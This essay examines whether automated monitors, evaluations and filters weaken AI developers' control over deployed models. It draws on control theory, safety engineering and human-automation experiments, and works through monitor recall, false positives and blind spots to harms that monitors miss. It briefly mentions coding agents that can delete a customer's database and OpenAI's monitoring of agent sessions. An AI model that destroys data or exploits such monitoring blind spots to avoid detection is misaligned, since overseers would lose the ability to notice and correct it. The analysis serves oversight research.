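# Does automation weaken developers' control over the AI systems they deploy?

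## What control over a deployed AI system consists of

Companies that build large AI models and run them for the public supervise those models mostly with other software. Programs test each new version, score its replies, raise alerts and close abusive accounts, and a comparatively small staff works from the results. People who study these systems disagree about whether this arrangement weakens a company's control over its product. Critics argue that staff who work from scores and alerts come to know less about what the system does, and so learn of trouble late and respond clumsily. Defenders answer that no staff could read more than a small fraction of the traffic, so automated supervision is most of the control a company has.

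Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reach them reliably, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion, which rules out events like the sunrise. For a system already in use, control can be defined more narrowly as the ability to learn what the system is doing and to change it, in time and in the way intended.

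Two parties can have control in this sense. The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system and supplies or runs it. The operator is the organisation or person that uses the system for some purpose, such as a bank that uses it as a customer-service assistant. Sometimes one organisation is both.

### The four parts of control

To control a deployed system, a developer needs a goal, information about the system, a means of changing it, and time to act. Safety engineers already use a similar list. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management with a focus on nuclear power, name four necessary conditions for control: a system model, observability, controllability and a preference function. A preference function ranks outcomes, as a goal does. Observability means that the controller can tell what state the system is in, and controllability means that the controller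 can change that state. The system model belongs with information because a reading is of little use to someone who does not know what it implies.

That list has no separate entry for time, but Chin and colleagues give a good reason to add one. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the boiler. The equivalent problem for an AI company is detection lag, the time between when a harmful behaviour starts and when the developer recognises it. The developer then needs more time to choose and carry out a response. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs with little guidance) can delete a customer's database in seconds, so an accurate alert the next morning would come too late to prevent the loss.

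Any of the four can be missing while the others are present. A developer may have excellent records of past behaviour but no way of altering a copy of the model on someone else's machine. Or it may have the means to intervene and fail to use them. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, and a switch that disables one faulty feature adds little if nobody on the night shift knows about it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as monitoring plus intervening, and warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control by giving someone responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

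Control also comes in degrees. A developer that cannot rule out a bad reply on any given occasion may still be able to keep such replies to one in a million. That rate may be all that matters for a search assistant, but each individual bad reply also matters when a system doses patients.

### What developers automate, and why

Developers automate four tasks:

- testing before release, with evaluations: sets of prompts or simulated jobs that software runs and grades;
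- monitoring in use, with automated monitors: software, often itself an AI model, that reads a system's activity and flags what looks wrong;
- enforcement against misuse, with programs that block requests or suspend accounts;
- maintenance, with tools that install new versions, look for faults and send traffic back to an older version when the new one misbehaves.

A flag only marks an item as possibly needing attention. What happens next depends on the degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, deciding and acting a machine does. A monitor that emails an engineer leaves the decision and the action to a person, while a filter that blocks a reply before anyone reads it handles both automatically.

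Volume is the main reason for all this. In October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier (Search Engine Roundtable, *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026). Other software calls Google's models through these APIs, and a token is a word or part of one. If a token averages three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, it would take close to 100 million people working around the clock to read all of it.

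That calculation overstates how much people would have to read. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, an October 2025 article about an earlier Google count, points out that tokens measure computing effort more than use, because newer models generate a lot of intermediate text before they answer. It cites an analysis in which one Gemini model used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. Even if the total is divided by 17, reading it would still take more than five million people working around the clock.

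### Three suspected losses

Critics suspect that automation costs the developer direct information, closeness to effects, and fine control.

Direct information is what staff learn by reading, using or watching the system themselves, rather than from a score, summary or alert. An engineer who reads fifty conversations may notice that a model has started to flatter its users, while the dashboard shows nothing because nobody thought to measure flattery. The worry is less about wrong measurements than missing ones, since somebody has to decide in advance what to measure.

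Closeness to effects depends on who hears from the people affected. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how an organisation that replaces front-line staff with software stops delegating to people who deal with customers every day and starts delegating to AI developers, who are generalists at some distance from those customers. A customer can complain to a clerk who treats them badly, but if a program does so, they may have nobody to complain to, or may not bother because they expect no result.

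Caetano and colleagues give the example of robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme. From 2015, it sent letters to recipients based on matched tax and benefit records and raised debts against those who did not reply. Previously, a person had gathered further evidence before a debt was raised. The government later agreed to repay more than 750 million dollars. The case is imperfect evidence about the role of information, because the scheme wrongly assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, and Caetano and colleagues say this error was known, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation.

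Control is blunt, rather than fine, when an intervention stops or changes far more than the behaviour it targets. A developer might discover that its model gives dangerous advice about one class of medicines and, with no quick way to correct only that, withdraw the model from every customer. It is less clear that automation is to blame for this kind of loss of control. Retraining a model to remove one behaviour can disturb others, whether a person or an automated tool noticed the problem. Some automated tools are also precise; for example, a filter can block a single topic, and a program can suspend a single account. The argument that automation makes control blunter has to be that staff who know the system only through aggregate scores cannot say exactly what needs fixing, and therefore choose the broadest intervention.

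Three terms from research on pilots and plant operators come up often in this debate. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people respond more slowly and less well when they must take over from automation they were only watching. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a related argument in 1983, that automation can make the work left to humans harder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well, without checking other evidence. All three terms describe individual operators, so applying them to a company requires further argument.

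### The opposing claim

Defenders of automated monitoring reply that critics compare it with an attentive human reader who does not exist at this scale. Without the monitor, nobody would read most of the traffic, and a team with detailed, first-hand knowledge of one conversation in a million, and no knowledge of the rest, does not control the system. Human work also has to be checked. Caetano and colleagues concede that an organisation that never measures its employees' decisions may know just as little about their quality.

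On this view, a monitor also adds to direct information, because it shows people where to look. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' internal sessions over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations had set off moderate-severity alerts and none had set off alerts of the highest severity. The moderate-severity alerts went to human teams for review, and a thousand conversations is few enough for people to read.

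OpenAI also claims that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found further incidents. If so, people who worked directly with the agents missed incidents that the software detected. I would not rely heavily on this claim if OpenAI is its only source, and there are other gaps in the evidence.

The employees were not searching systematically, and neither count includes incidents that both they and the monitor missed. Many of the alerts also came from staff who were deliberately provoking the agents. The checks took place after the agents had acted, so they provided information but no time to intervene beforehand.

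### Where the system runs

How much a developer can learn or do depends heavily on whose computers the model runs on. The table shows typical arrangements, though contracts and privacy settings can change them. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. An isolated network has no connection to the supplier or the public internet.

| Form of deployment | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
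|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Requests, replies and actions, within its privacy promises; little of what customers do with the results | Model, instructions and filters, at any time | One request, one account, one feature or the whole service |
| Another company's cloud | What the cloud company passes on, often totals and abuse reports without the text | New versions, which the cloud company must install | Future supply; individual users only through the cloud company |
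| Published model weights | Public reports and whatever users volunteer | Later versions; copies already downloaded stay as they are | Its own distribution, but no copy already in use |
| An isolated network | What the operator chooses to hand over | Updates that the operator accepts | Nothing remotely |

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the last of these positions to a US appeals court in April 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said that once the Pentagon has deployed its technology, Anthropic has no visibility, no technical ability to intervene and no "kill switch". Better monitoring software at the company's offices would not provide any of these.

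An operator can have more or less control than the developer, depending on who runs the model. A firm that downloads published weights can record every reply, retrain the model and refuse all updates. The developer gave up that control by publishing the weights. On its own service, the developer can replace the model overnight, and an operator who built a product on the old one has to adapt. Operators and developers also look at different things. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an operator who checks single outputs while developers analyse behaviour over time, so each may miss what is obvious to the other.

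In the Anthropic case, the government objected to an "operational veto" over lawful uses and to software restrictions it might not know about. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the company's lawyer replied that Anthropic could not alter its tools without the military's permission. Yet an operator does not automatically gain the control a developer loses, and both can have too little at once. At the May 2026 hearing, Judge Katsas said the government's concern remained even without a kill switch because "The model is unpredictable", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

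### What would count as evidence

Automation can be said to weaken control only in comparison with something else the developer could actually have done, and the choice of comparison matters a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its staff can read 10,000. If they read at random, they will find about one harmful conversation a day. Now suppose a monitor flags 10,000 conversations for them to read, 600 of them harmful. Its recall, the share of harmful conversations that it flags, is 60%. The other 9,400 flags are false positives, or flags on harmless conversations, but the same staff now find 600 harmful conversations a day instead of about one.

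Suppose, though, that 300 of the 400 missed cases are of one new kind that the monitor cannot recognise. Staff who read only flagged conversations would never see one, while staff who read conversations at random would see one about every three days. If staff moved a tenth of their reading from flagged to random conversations, they would find about 60 fewer known cases a day but would find a case of the new kind about once a month. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the new kind is, which nobody can know before reading a case.

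An experiment should give similar people the same task with more and with less automation, at a realistic workload, and measure both the average result and what happens when the automation is wrong. It would support the critics if people with more automation missed more of its errors or recovered more slowly, and the defenders if people with less automation couldn't keep up with the work. In a study of operating records, people must read a random sample of the unflagged activity to estimate what the monitor missed, because the number of flags alone gives almost no information about the share of problems it caught.

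Fieldwork needs to compare the same team before and after a change, or two teams that differ in little else. Incident reports begin with a failure, so to read them fairly, researchers need to compare them with failures that monitors caught early and ask whether staff without a monitor would have noticed the problem sooner. Contracts and rules establish who may stop a system, but researchers also need to check whether that party can do so in practice.

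The strongest evidence for the critics would be a longer detection lag, or cruder interventions, for the same kind of harm after a developer cut back on first-hand reading. Shorter lags and narrower interventions after the developer introduced monitors would be evidence against them. Even this before-and-after comparison has a weakness, because developers tend to automate while their traffic is growing. If a company's volume quadrupled in a year, a rise in missed harms could come from the monitors or from the growth.

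## Theory: why automation might weaken or strengthen control

Theory can help separate the effect of monitors from the effect of growth, because in a theoretical model one can change the monitor and hold the volume fixed. Most of this theory comes from chemical plants, economics and the mathematics of communication, and much of it is older than the AI systems it is now used to explain. Several of the arguments critics make against automation also support the case for it.

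### The watcher who must take over

The critics draw most on Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge starts with a designer who sees a plant's operators as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The remaining operators have to monitor the automatic system and do whatever the designer could not think how to automate, which includes taking over when something goes wrong.

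People who only monitor an automated process gradually lose the skills they need to take it over. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner again, and when the readings swing, they cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction. Operators also lose knowledge of the process, because people readily recall only what they use often and learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that staff had gained under manual control, which later staff would not have.

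The watcher also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators might come into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone responding to an alarm has to act before building up any such picture. Because the process is already going wrong by then, the job requires someone more skilled and less busy than usual, and the watcher is unlikely to be either.

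Monitoring an automated system is hard in itself. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge also calls it "an impossible task" for a person to check each of a computer's decisions as it makes them, if the computer was installed because it decides faster and better than people.

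Psychologists have since tested parts of Bainbridge's argument in the laboratory, but not all of it applies to AI developers. Her plant operators could take over the controls, but a developer's staff could not answer a model's millions of requests by hand. For them, taking over means working out what has gone wrong and then correcting the model or stopping it. This requires knowledge, which they could still lose, but not manual skill. It is less clear what knowledge they have to lose. The plants had once run under manual control, but a company that has always used automated monitors never had staff who knew all of its traffic. The risk at such a company is that newer staff never learn to investigate a strange conversation without a machine's summary of it.

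How much operators' skills decay depends on how their work is designed. Bainbridge suggested giving plant operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that wasn't possible. An AI company could have its engineers read raw conversations for an hour a week, or rehearse an incident using a fault planted by a colleague. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies. Systems that rarely need human intervention may require the most spending on training, even though it seems least necessary there, because their staff get little experience from daily work.

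Whether a person has to take over depends on how much would be lost by stopping the system. Bainbridge advised making shutdown automatic where it is simple and causes little loss. An aircraft in flight can't just be shut down. A chatbot's image feature is more like the simple case, and a system that a hospital depends on hour by hour is more like the aircraft. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the company should not build the plant. This rule applies to a coding agent that can delete a database in seconds.

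Of the factors discussed here, the limit on human attention depends least on how a system is designed, and it supports the case for automation. Bainbridge concluded that because people can't keep watching for rare abnormalities, a machine has to. Critics who cite her against automated monitors in general leave out this conclusion. She objected to leaving a person to supervise the automation and step in when it fails.

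The "impossible task" arises only where checking a decision is as hard as making it. A reviewer may be unable to tell whether an agent's 2,000 lines of code are correct, but can easily see that the agent has deleted the customer's files. Bainbridge allowed for this kind of check, in which a person judges whether the computer's decisions are acceptable without retracing how it made them, but it helps little when a bad result looks like a good one.

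The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, applies the same argument to AI. People stay competent to oversee a system through practice, and AI now does the work that gave them that practice. As evidence of urgency, the article cites a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65% and the leading model about 94%. Those scores show that models have overtaken the people who oversee them, not that those people have lost skill. Practice can restore lost skill, but it cannot make a reviewer better than a system that was always better at the task.

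### A company that sees only through its software

Bainbridge wrote about one person at a control panel, and *Organizations as Digital Enactment Systems* (Constantiou, Joshi and Stelmaszak, 2023) makes a related argument about whole organisations. It adapts an older theory in which people in an organisation scan their surroundings, interpret what they find and learn from it. Digital systems can gradually replace people in all three activities. In the end, software gathers the information, interprets it and acts on it with almost no human help, and the organisation knows the outside world only through its own systems.

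"Enactment" means that the organisation partly creates the environment it then reads. The paper's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Their orders move the market prices they read next.

In Logothetis's University of Ottawa article *AI risks turning organizations into self-serving organisms if humans removed*, Joshi, one of the three, says that staff may as a result become less able, or entirely unable, to recognise automation bias, notice shifts in the environment and act on them. According to the article, digital systems are also expected to make scanning and interpretation more efficient and precise. An organisation could therefore get better at measuring what it already tracks while becoming less able to notice anything else.

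An AI developer could weaken its control over its systems without intending to. If staff read only the conversations that an automated monitor flags, they miss any new kind of harm that the monitor cannot recognise. If the developer also trains each new monitor on the conversations that staff confirmed as harmful, the new kind of harm never enters the training data, and the next monitor misses it too. The number of confirmed harms may even fall from month to month, which the developer could mistake for an improvement.

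At high volume, it is hard to avoid having software choose most of what people read, but the rest of that loop depends on design. Having people read a small random sample breaks the loop, and so does a complaints address that a person answers. AI developers also have sources of information that a trading firm lacks, because their own staff use the product and journalists and outside researchers probe it.

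Checks inside a company may be weaker than they look. Caetano and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a business unit manages its own risks, a compliance team advises and checks, and internal auditors report to the board. Auditors are used to asking people why they made a decision. When software has generated the rules from data, auditors may be unable to read the rules and may have nobody to ask about them. A company can reduce this problem by making its systems record the reasons for their decisions, but the record helps only if it is accurate.

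Constantiou and colleagues theorise about a possible future and do not claim to have measured any present company. The same three researchers take a different view in *Artificial Intelligence as an Organizing Capability Arising from Human‐Algorithm Relations*, where they locate AI in the relations between people and algorithms and object to treating it as an independent entity within an organisation. This view is hard to reconcile with software replacing people altogether, and fits better with a developer whose engineers tune the monitors every week.

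### Acting on a wrong picture

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a theory of the accidents that happen when the picture is wrong. She first set it out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, and gives a recent version in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Leveson treats accidents as failures of control, whereas engineers used to explain them by the failure of a part or a person. Control can fail even when every part works as its designer intended.

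In her account, every controller, whether a person or a program, has a process model that represents the current state of the process. The controller uses the model to choose actions and updates it with feedback from the process. The model can be wrong from the start, or become wrong because feedback is incorrect, missing or late. Managers are controllers too, so a company contains many of these control loops, one above another.

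Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed would not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted, and gas built up. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare.

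The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots, and the operators had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. They took the alarms and pressure swings as normal for a start-up. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

Critics of automation can point out that engineers had set up the control software for normal running, so it gave little help during the restart, when the operators most needed it. Management also seemed to rely on operators to notice anything unusual and stop the process, without giving them the information or training to do so. But Leveson also faults the software for not stopping the process when temperature and pressure became unsafe, so in that respect the plant had too little automation.

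Closer watching would not have corrected the belief about the catalyst either, since the designers and operators shared it. News of similar incidents at other Shell plants might have corrected it. An AI company could make the same mistake if it tested a model for some dangerous behaviour, found none, and never repeated the test after retraining.

A controller must act on a model of the process it controls. Whether automation makes that model worse depends on how it changes the feedback the controller receives. A dashboard that replaces customers' letters with an average score removes feedback, while a monitor that checks conversations nobody would otherwise have read adds it. Leveson expects AI to worsen the problems of people who supervise automated plants, but she says so in a single sentence and offers no evidence specific to AI.

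### How many responses a controller needs

Mathematicians and economists have tried to establish limits on what any controller can do. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), proved one in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He modeled control as a game using a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row, the controller sees the row and chooses a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. He assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to different disturbances gives different outcomes.

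Suppose a developer faces eight possible faults and has two responses, such as returning to an older model or tightening a filter. Suppose also that under either response, each fault leads to a different outcome. At most two faults can then end in the same outcome, one under each response, so the eight faults lead to at least four different outcomes, however well the developer chooses. To bring all eight to the same harmless outcome, the developer would need at least eight responses. In general, r faults and c responses leave at least r/c different outcomes, which Ashby called the law of requisite variety.

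Automation can supply a variety of responses through narrow filters and suspensions, while a few people working by hand might have time only for cruder measures. But a controller can use many responses only if it can tell the faults apart. Ashby argued that a regulator's capacity to carry information limits how much it can regulate.

One of his exercises describes a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre in ways that take a million bits a day to describe. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) The general's ten signallers can together send him 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of the total. Even with complete intelligence, he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. A safety team that reads a few hundred conversations out of millions also has too little capacity, both to receive information and to send instructions.

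Critics of the law say its main assumption often fails. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives the example of a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. It copes with a complicated environment because these blind movements normally bring it somewhere favourable. Ashby had covered such cases in a weaker version of the theorem, in which the minimum falls to r/(kc) if the same outcome can appear up to k times in a column.

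In the extreme case, shutting the service down produces the same outcome, no service, for all eight faults, so one response is enough. The theorem therefore allows control with few responses if each one covers many faults, as blunt control does. Its measure of regulation is the number of different outcomes, regardless of their value, so a permanent shutdown counts as perfect regulation. A developer that wants to keep the harmless part of its service running needs more varied responses and the information to choose between them.

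Ashby also considered controllers that detect a fault only through its effects, as a thermostat detects an open window only when the room cools. Such a controller can never be perfect, because the better it holds the outcome steady, the less information it receives about the fault. Bainbridge similarly noticed that automatic corrections in industrial plants could hide a developing fault until it was beyond control. A filter that silently blocks bad replies could likewise hide a worsening model from staff who judge it by customer complaints. The developer can easily guard against this by counting the blocked replies and watching the trend.

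### How much a controller can do without looking

Even with many responses, a controller may not know which to use. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), worked out what information is worth to it. They measure uncertainty in bits. A system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states carries 3 bits of uncertainty, since three yes-or-no answers would identify the state. Their main theorem is:

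ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

ΔH(closed) is the uncertainty that a controller can remove with feedback. ΔH(open) is the most that any controller could remove without observing the system. I(X;C) is the information that the controller C obtains about the system's state X. So each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond ΔH(open).

A simple example is a dial with eight equally likely positions, which a controller has to set to zero and can turn any number of steps. A controller that can't observe the dial gains nothing by turning it, because all eight positions are still equally likely afterward. With 1 bit of information, telling it whether the dial is in the upper or lower half, the controller can turn the dial back four steps if it is in the upper half, which leaves four possible positions. With 2 bits it can get down to two positions, and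 it needs all 3 bits to be sure of reaching zero.

If the controller has a reset button that sends the dial to zero from any position, it can remove all 3 bits of uncertainty without observing the dial, and observing it would add nothing. Touchette and Lloyd note this exception in their own example, a system with two states and a controller that can only leave the state alone or flip it.

A developer that knows little about what its model is doing can still shut it down, but it needs information to correct one behaviour without changing the others. This supports the critics' suspicion that developers who lose direct information will end up relying on blunter interventions, such as shutdowns.

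*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) gives this form of the theorem's bound for a single action by the controller and mentions a comparable result for repeated actions. In a longer paper by the same pair, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, the blind-control term is the best result over every possible starting distribution, because an observation changes what the controller knows and so what a fixed action can achieve. The bound is also an upper limit, and a controller may not use all the information it has.

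Uncertainty is also an incomplete measure of control. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit it a prerequisite for control. Their measure weights each state by its probability, not by how much harm it does. If the odds are the same, removing doubt about which of two greetings a model will use counts as much as removing doubt about whether it will leak a password.

The mathematics does not require the controller to be human. If the controller is the whole company, including software that acts by itself, everything a monitor reads can count as information the controller has. Defenders of automation usually have this definition in mind, while critics usually count only the staff. Under that narrower definition, the controller has only the information that reaches the staff, and a yes-or-no flag gives them at most 1 bit about a conversation that may be thousands of words long. The staff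 matter most for tasks a program cannot do alone, such as deciding that the monitor is checking for the wrong thing.

### What gets lost between layers

Information that reaches one team still has to reach the people with authority to act, and their instructions have to travel back. The economist Oliver Williamson modelled this problem in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If each hand-off preserves a fraction *a* of those intentions and the losses compound, *m* hand-offs preserve *a* to the power *m*. With *a* at 0.9, four hand-offs preserve about 0.66.

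A company with four levels has only three hand-offs, so it keeps about 0.73, and 0.66 is the figure for a company with five. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote Williamson's evidence for the compounding, which came from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl became a recognisable cat. People who passed on stories in this way were often satisfied that they had left out nothing important.

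Williamson applied the idea to information going up as well as to orders coming down. An executive who adds a layer directs more people but knows less about each of them. In an AI company, information about a harmful conversation might be handed off four times, first as a flag, then as a line in a machine-written summary, an item in a team's weekly report, and a sentence in an executive's briefing.

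Automation could lengthen or shorten the chain of reports that reaches an executive. Software can copy a transcript any number of times without error, and the executive can read the original and skip every layer in between. But every summary leaves something out, whether a person or a program writes it. A developer therefore loses the most information when it adds machine summaries and also makes the originals hard to reach.

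Williamson's calculation ignores change over time and assumes that the loss is equal at every hand-off and that nobody systematically makes up for what others lose. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* casts doubt on the last assumption. It uses a theory of how people influence one another in networks to argue that ties between colleagues at the same level may limit the loss.

Williamson's critics also dispute his main conclusion that control loss limits the size of firms. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that control loss need not limit size if employees cannot tell when they are being checked. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this argument and cite a mathematical refutation. They go further than Williamson and conjecture, from a simulation, that every organisation eventually reaches a point where its leaders know too little to diagnose its problems and so cannot fix them.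 Their result is more useful as a warning about where losses can lead than as a forecast for any company, because they assume that every exchange garbles some information.

*The Transmission of Control through Organizational Hierarchy* reports on 215 departments, using 2,363 questionnaires. Control over results passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but control over people's behavior showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depended on local conditions. If AI companies are similar, their executives will have reliable information about scores and targets but a poor idea of how the model behaves.

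Automation can also produce bad results when it follows instructions faithfully. Caetano and colleagues observe that managers may not be used to stating objectives as precisely as AI requires, and that software will not apply common sense to an unclear instruction. A clerk might question a foolish order or quietly adjust it, but a program carries it out exactly. In Williamson's terms this is perfect control, even though customers get the full effect of the mistake.

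### Flags and readers

A hypothetical example shows how monitoring and volume interact, though none of these results gives a figure for a working service. Suppose customers start 10 million agent runs a day, each a job that an AI agent carries out from start to finish, and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of the harmful runs. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000 runs. Staff can read 500 flags a day.

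Fewer than 1% of the flags are on harmful runs, so if staff read 500 flags a day at random, they will find four or five harmful runs. If they instead read 500 runs a day at random, they would find one harmful run every 200 days. The monitor therefore lets them find about 900 times as many harmful runs with the same amount of reading. Even so, they miss more than 95% of the harmful runs, most of which the monitor correctly flagged but nobody has reviewed.

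The table shows what happens if activity grows tenfold while the staff and the rate of harm stay the same. It also shows what happens with a better monitor, which wrongly flags only 0.001% of harmless runs.

| Runs a day | Harmful runs | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Total flags | Harmful runs found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 0.1% | 10,090 | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100,900 | 4.5 | 0.45% |
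| 10 million | 100 | 0.001% | 190 | 90 | 90% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.001% | 1,900 | 237 | 24% |

With the better monitor and the original volume, staff can read every flag and still have time to read 310 randomly chosen runs. Recall and the number of staff are the same in every row, so the improvement comes entirely from having fewer false positives to read.

At 100 million runs, even a monitor with no false positives would produce 900 flags, and 500 readings would cover little more than half of them. The company would then have to hire more readers or automate more of the review, perhaps by adding a second monitor to screen the first one's flags. In the original case, if the second monitor kept 95% of the correct flags and only 2% of the false ones, about 286 flags would remain, and staff could read them all and find 85 or 86 harmful runs. But they would see only runs that both monitors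 had flagged, unless they kept some time for reading runs at random.

The software could instead block every flagged run without waiting for a person. In the original case, that would stop 90 harmful runs and about 10,000 harmless ones each day. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much harm the 90 runs would do and how sure a developer should be before stopping a run.

The assumption that staff pick flags at random is too pessimistic. Many monitors score each item, so staff can start with the most suspicious, and if the scores are good, the top 500 could include most of the 90. Other assumptions are too optimistic, since reviewers will sometimes look at a harmful run and see nothing wrong, and monitors miss some kinds of harm altogether.

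The share of harmful runs found can also mislead when many of the runs have a common cause. In both of the 0.1% cases, staff find four or five harmful runs a day. If one faulty feature causes a fifth of all harmful runs, staff will find a run caused by it about once a day at either volume, and may be able to fix the feature for everyone. The detection lag is then no longer at the higher volume, but ten times as many harmful runs happen during it.

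Better automated monitoring therefore lets staff spend more of their reading on real problems, while more automated activity leaves a larger share of the problems unread. If activity grows tenfold and the company hires nobody, the monitor's false positive rate has to fall from 0.1% to about 0.009% just to keep the share of problems found at 4.5%.

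## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Monitors and filters leave some work to people, who have to read the flags correctly and step in when the software misses something. For more than thirty years, psychologists have tested how well people do this. They usually give students or professionals a simulated task, automate part of it, and then make something fail.

### Taking over and failing to notice

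In 1995 Endsley and Kiris published an experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem. Students did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions using rules its designers wrote. Some students made every decision themselves, some shared the decisions with the program, and others only watched it decide. When the program failed and the students had to decide alone, those who had been out of the loop took longer and had less situation awareness. Students who had shared the decisions were better prepared than those who had only watched. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to students passively receiving answers instead of actively working on the problem.

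If they were right, showing people more information will not help much unless those people also have a task that uses it. An engineer who traces a fault through fifty conversations will probably be better prepared for the next fault than one who reads an accurate summary of those conversations.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, compared more ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. People recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. But when other researchers later ranked the conditions from least to most automated, recovery showed almost no overall trend, and situation awareness rose with automation. The effect seems to depend on which part of the job the computer takes over, and not only on how much of it.

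People have to notice a failure before they can take over. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in 1993 with a simulated flight task. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine readings, and they were supposed to catch any fault the system missed. The system was equally reliable throughout for one group, while its reliability alternated between high and low for the other. The group with constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults that the system missed, compared with 82% for the group with changing reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

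When the volunteers had no other task, they detected the failures efficiently whichever kind of automation they had. So they could see the faults, but had been attending to something else. An engineer who glances at a safety dashboard between other jobs is in a similar position. A reviewer who only reads flagged conversations is closer to the volunteers with a single task, except that those volunteers could also see what the automation had missed.

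A company could plant known faults at irregular intervals and record who notices them. This would give staff some of the same reason to keep looking that an unreliable monitor gives them, without making the monitor itself less reliable, which no company would do to keep staff attentive.

### Where the loss becomes steep

Single experiments of this kind are small, and their results vary a lot. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them published with another colleague. Its main result, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails.

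The meta-analysis divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might highlight abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the drug through a pump. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at a given stage or also takes over later stages.

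Few of the original experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell every time, and 0 means there was no consistent relation. The table shows the average correlations.

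| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second task done at the same time | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

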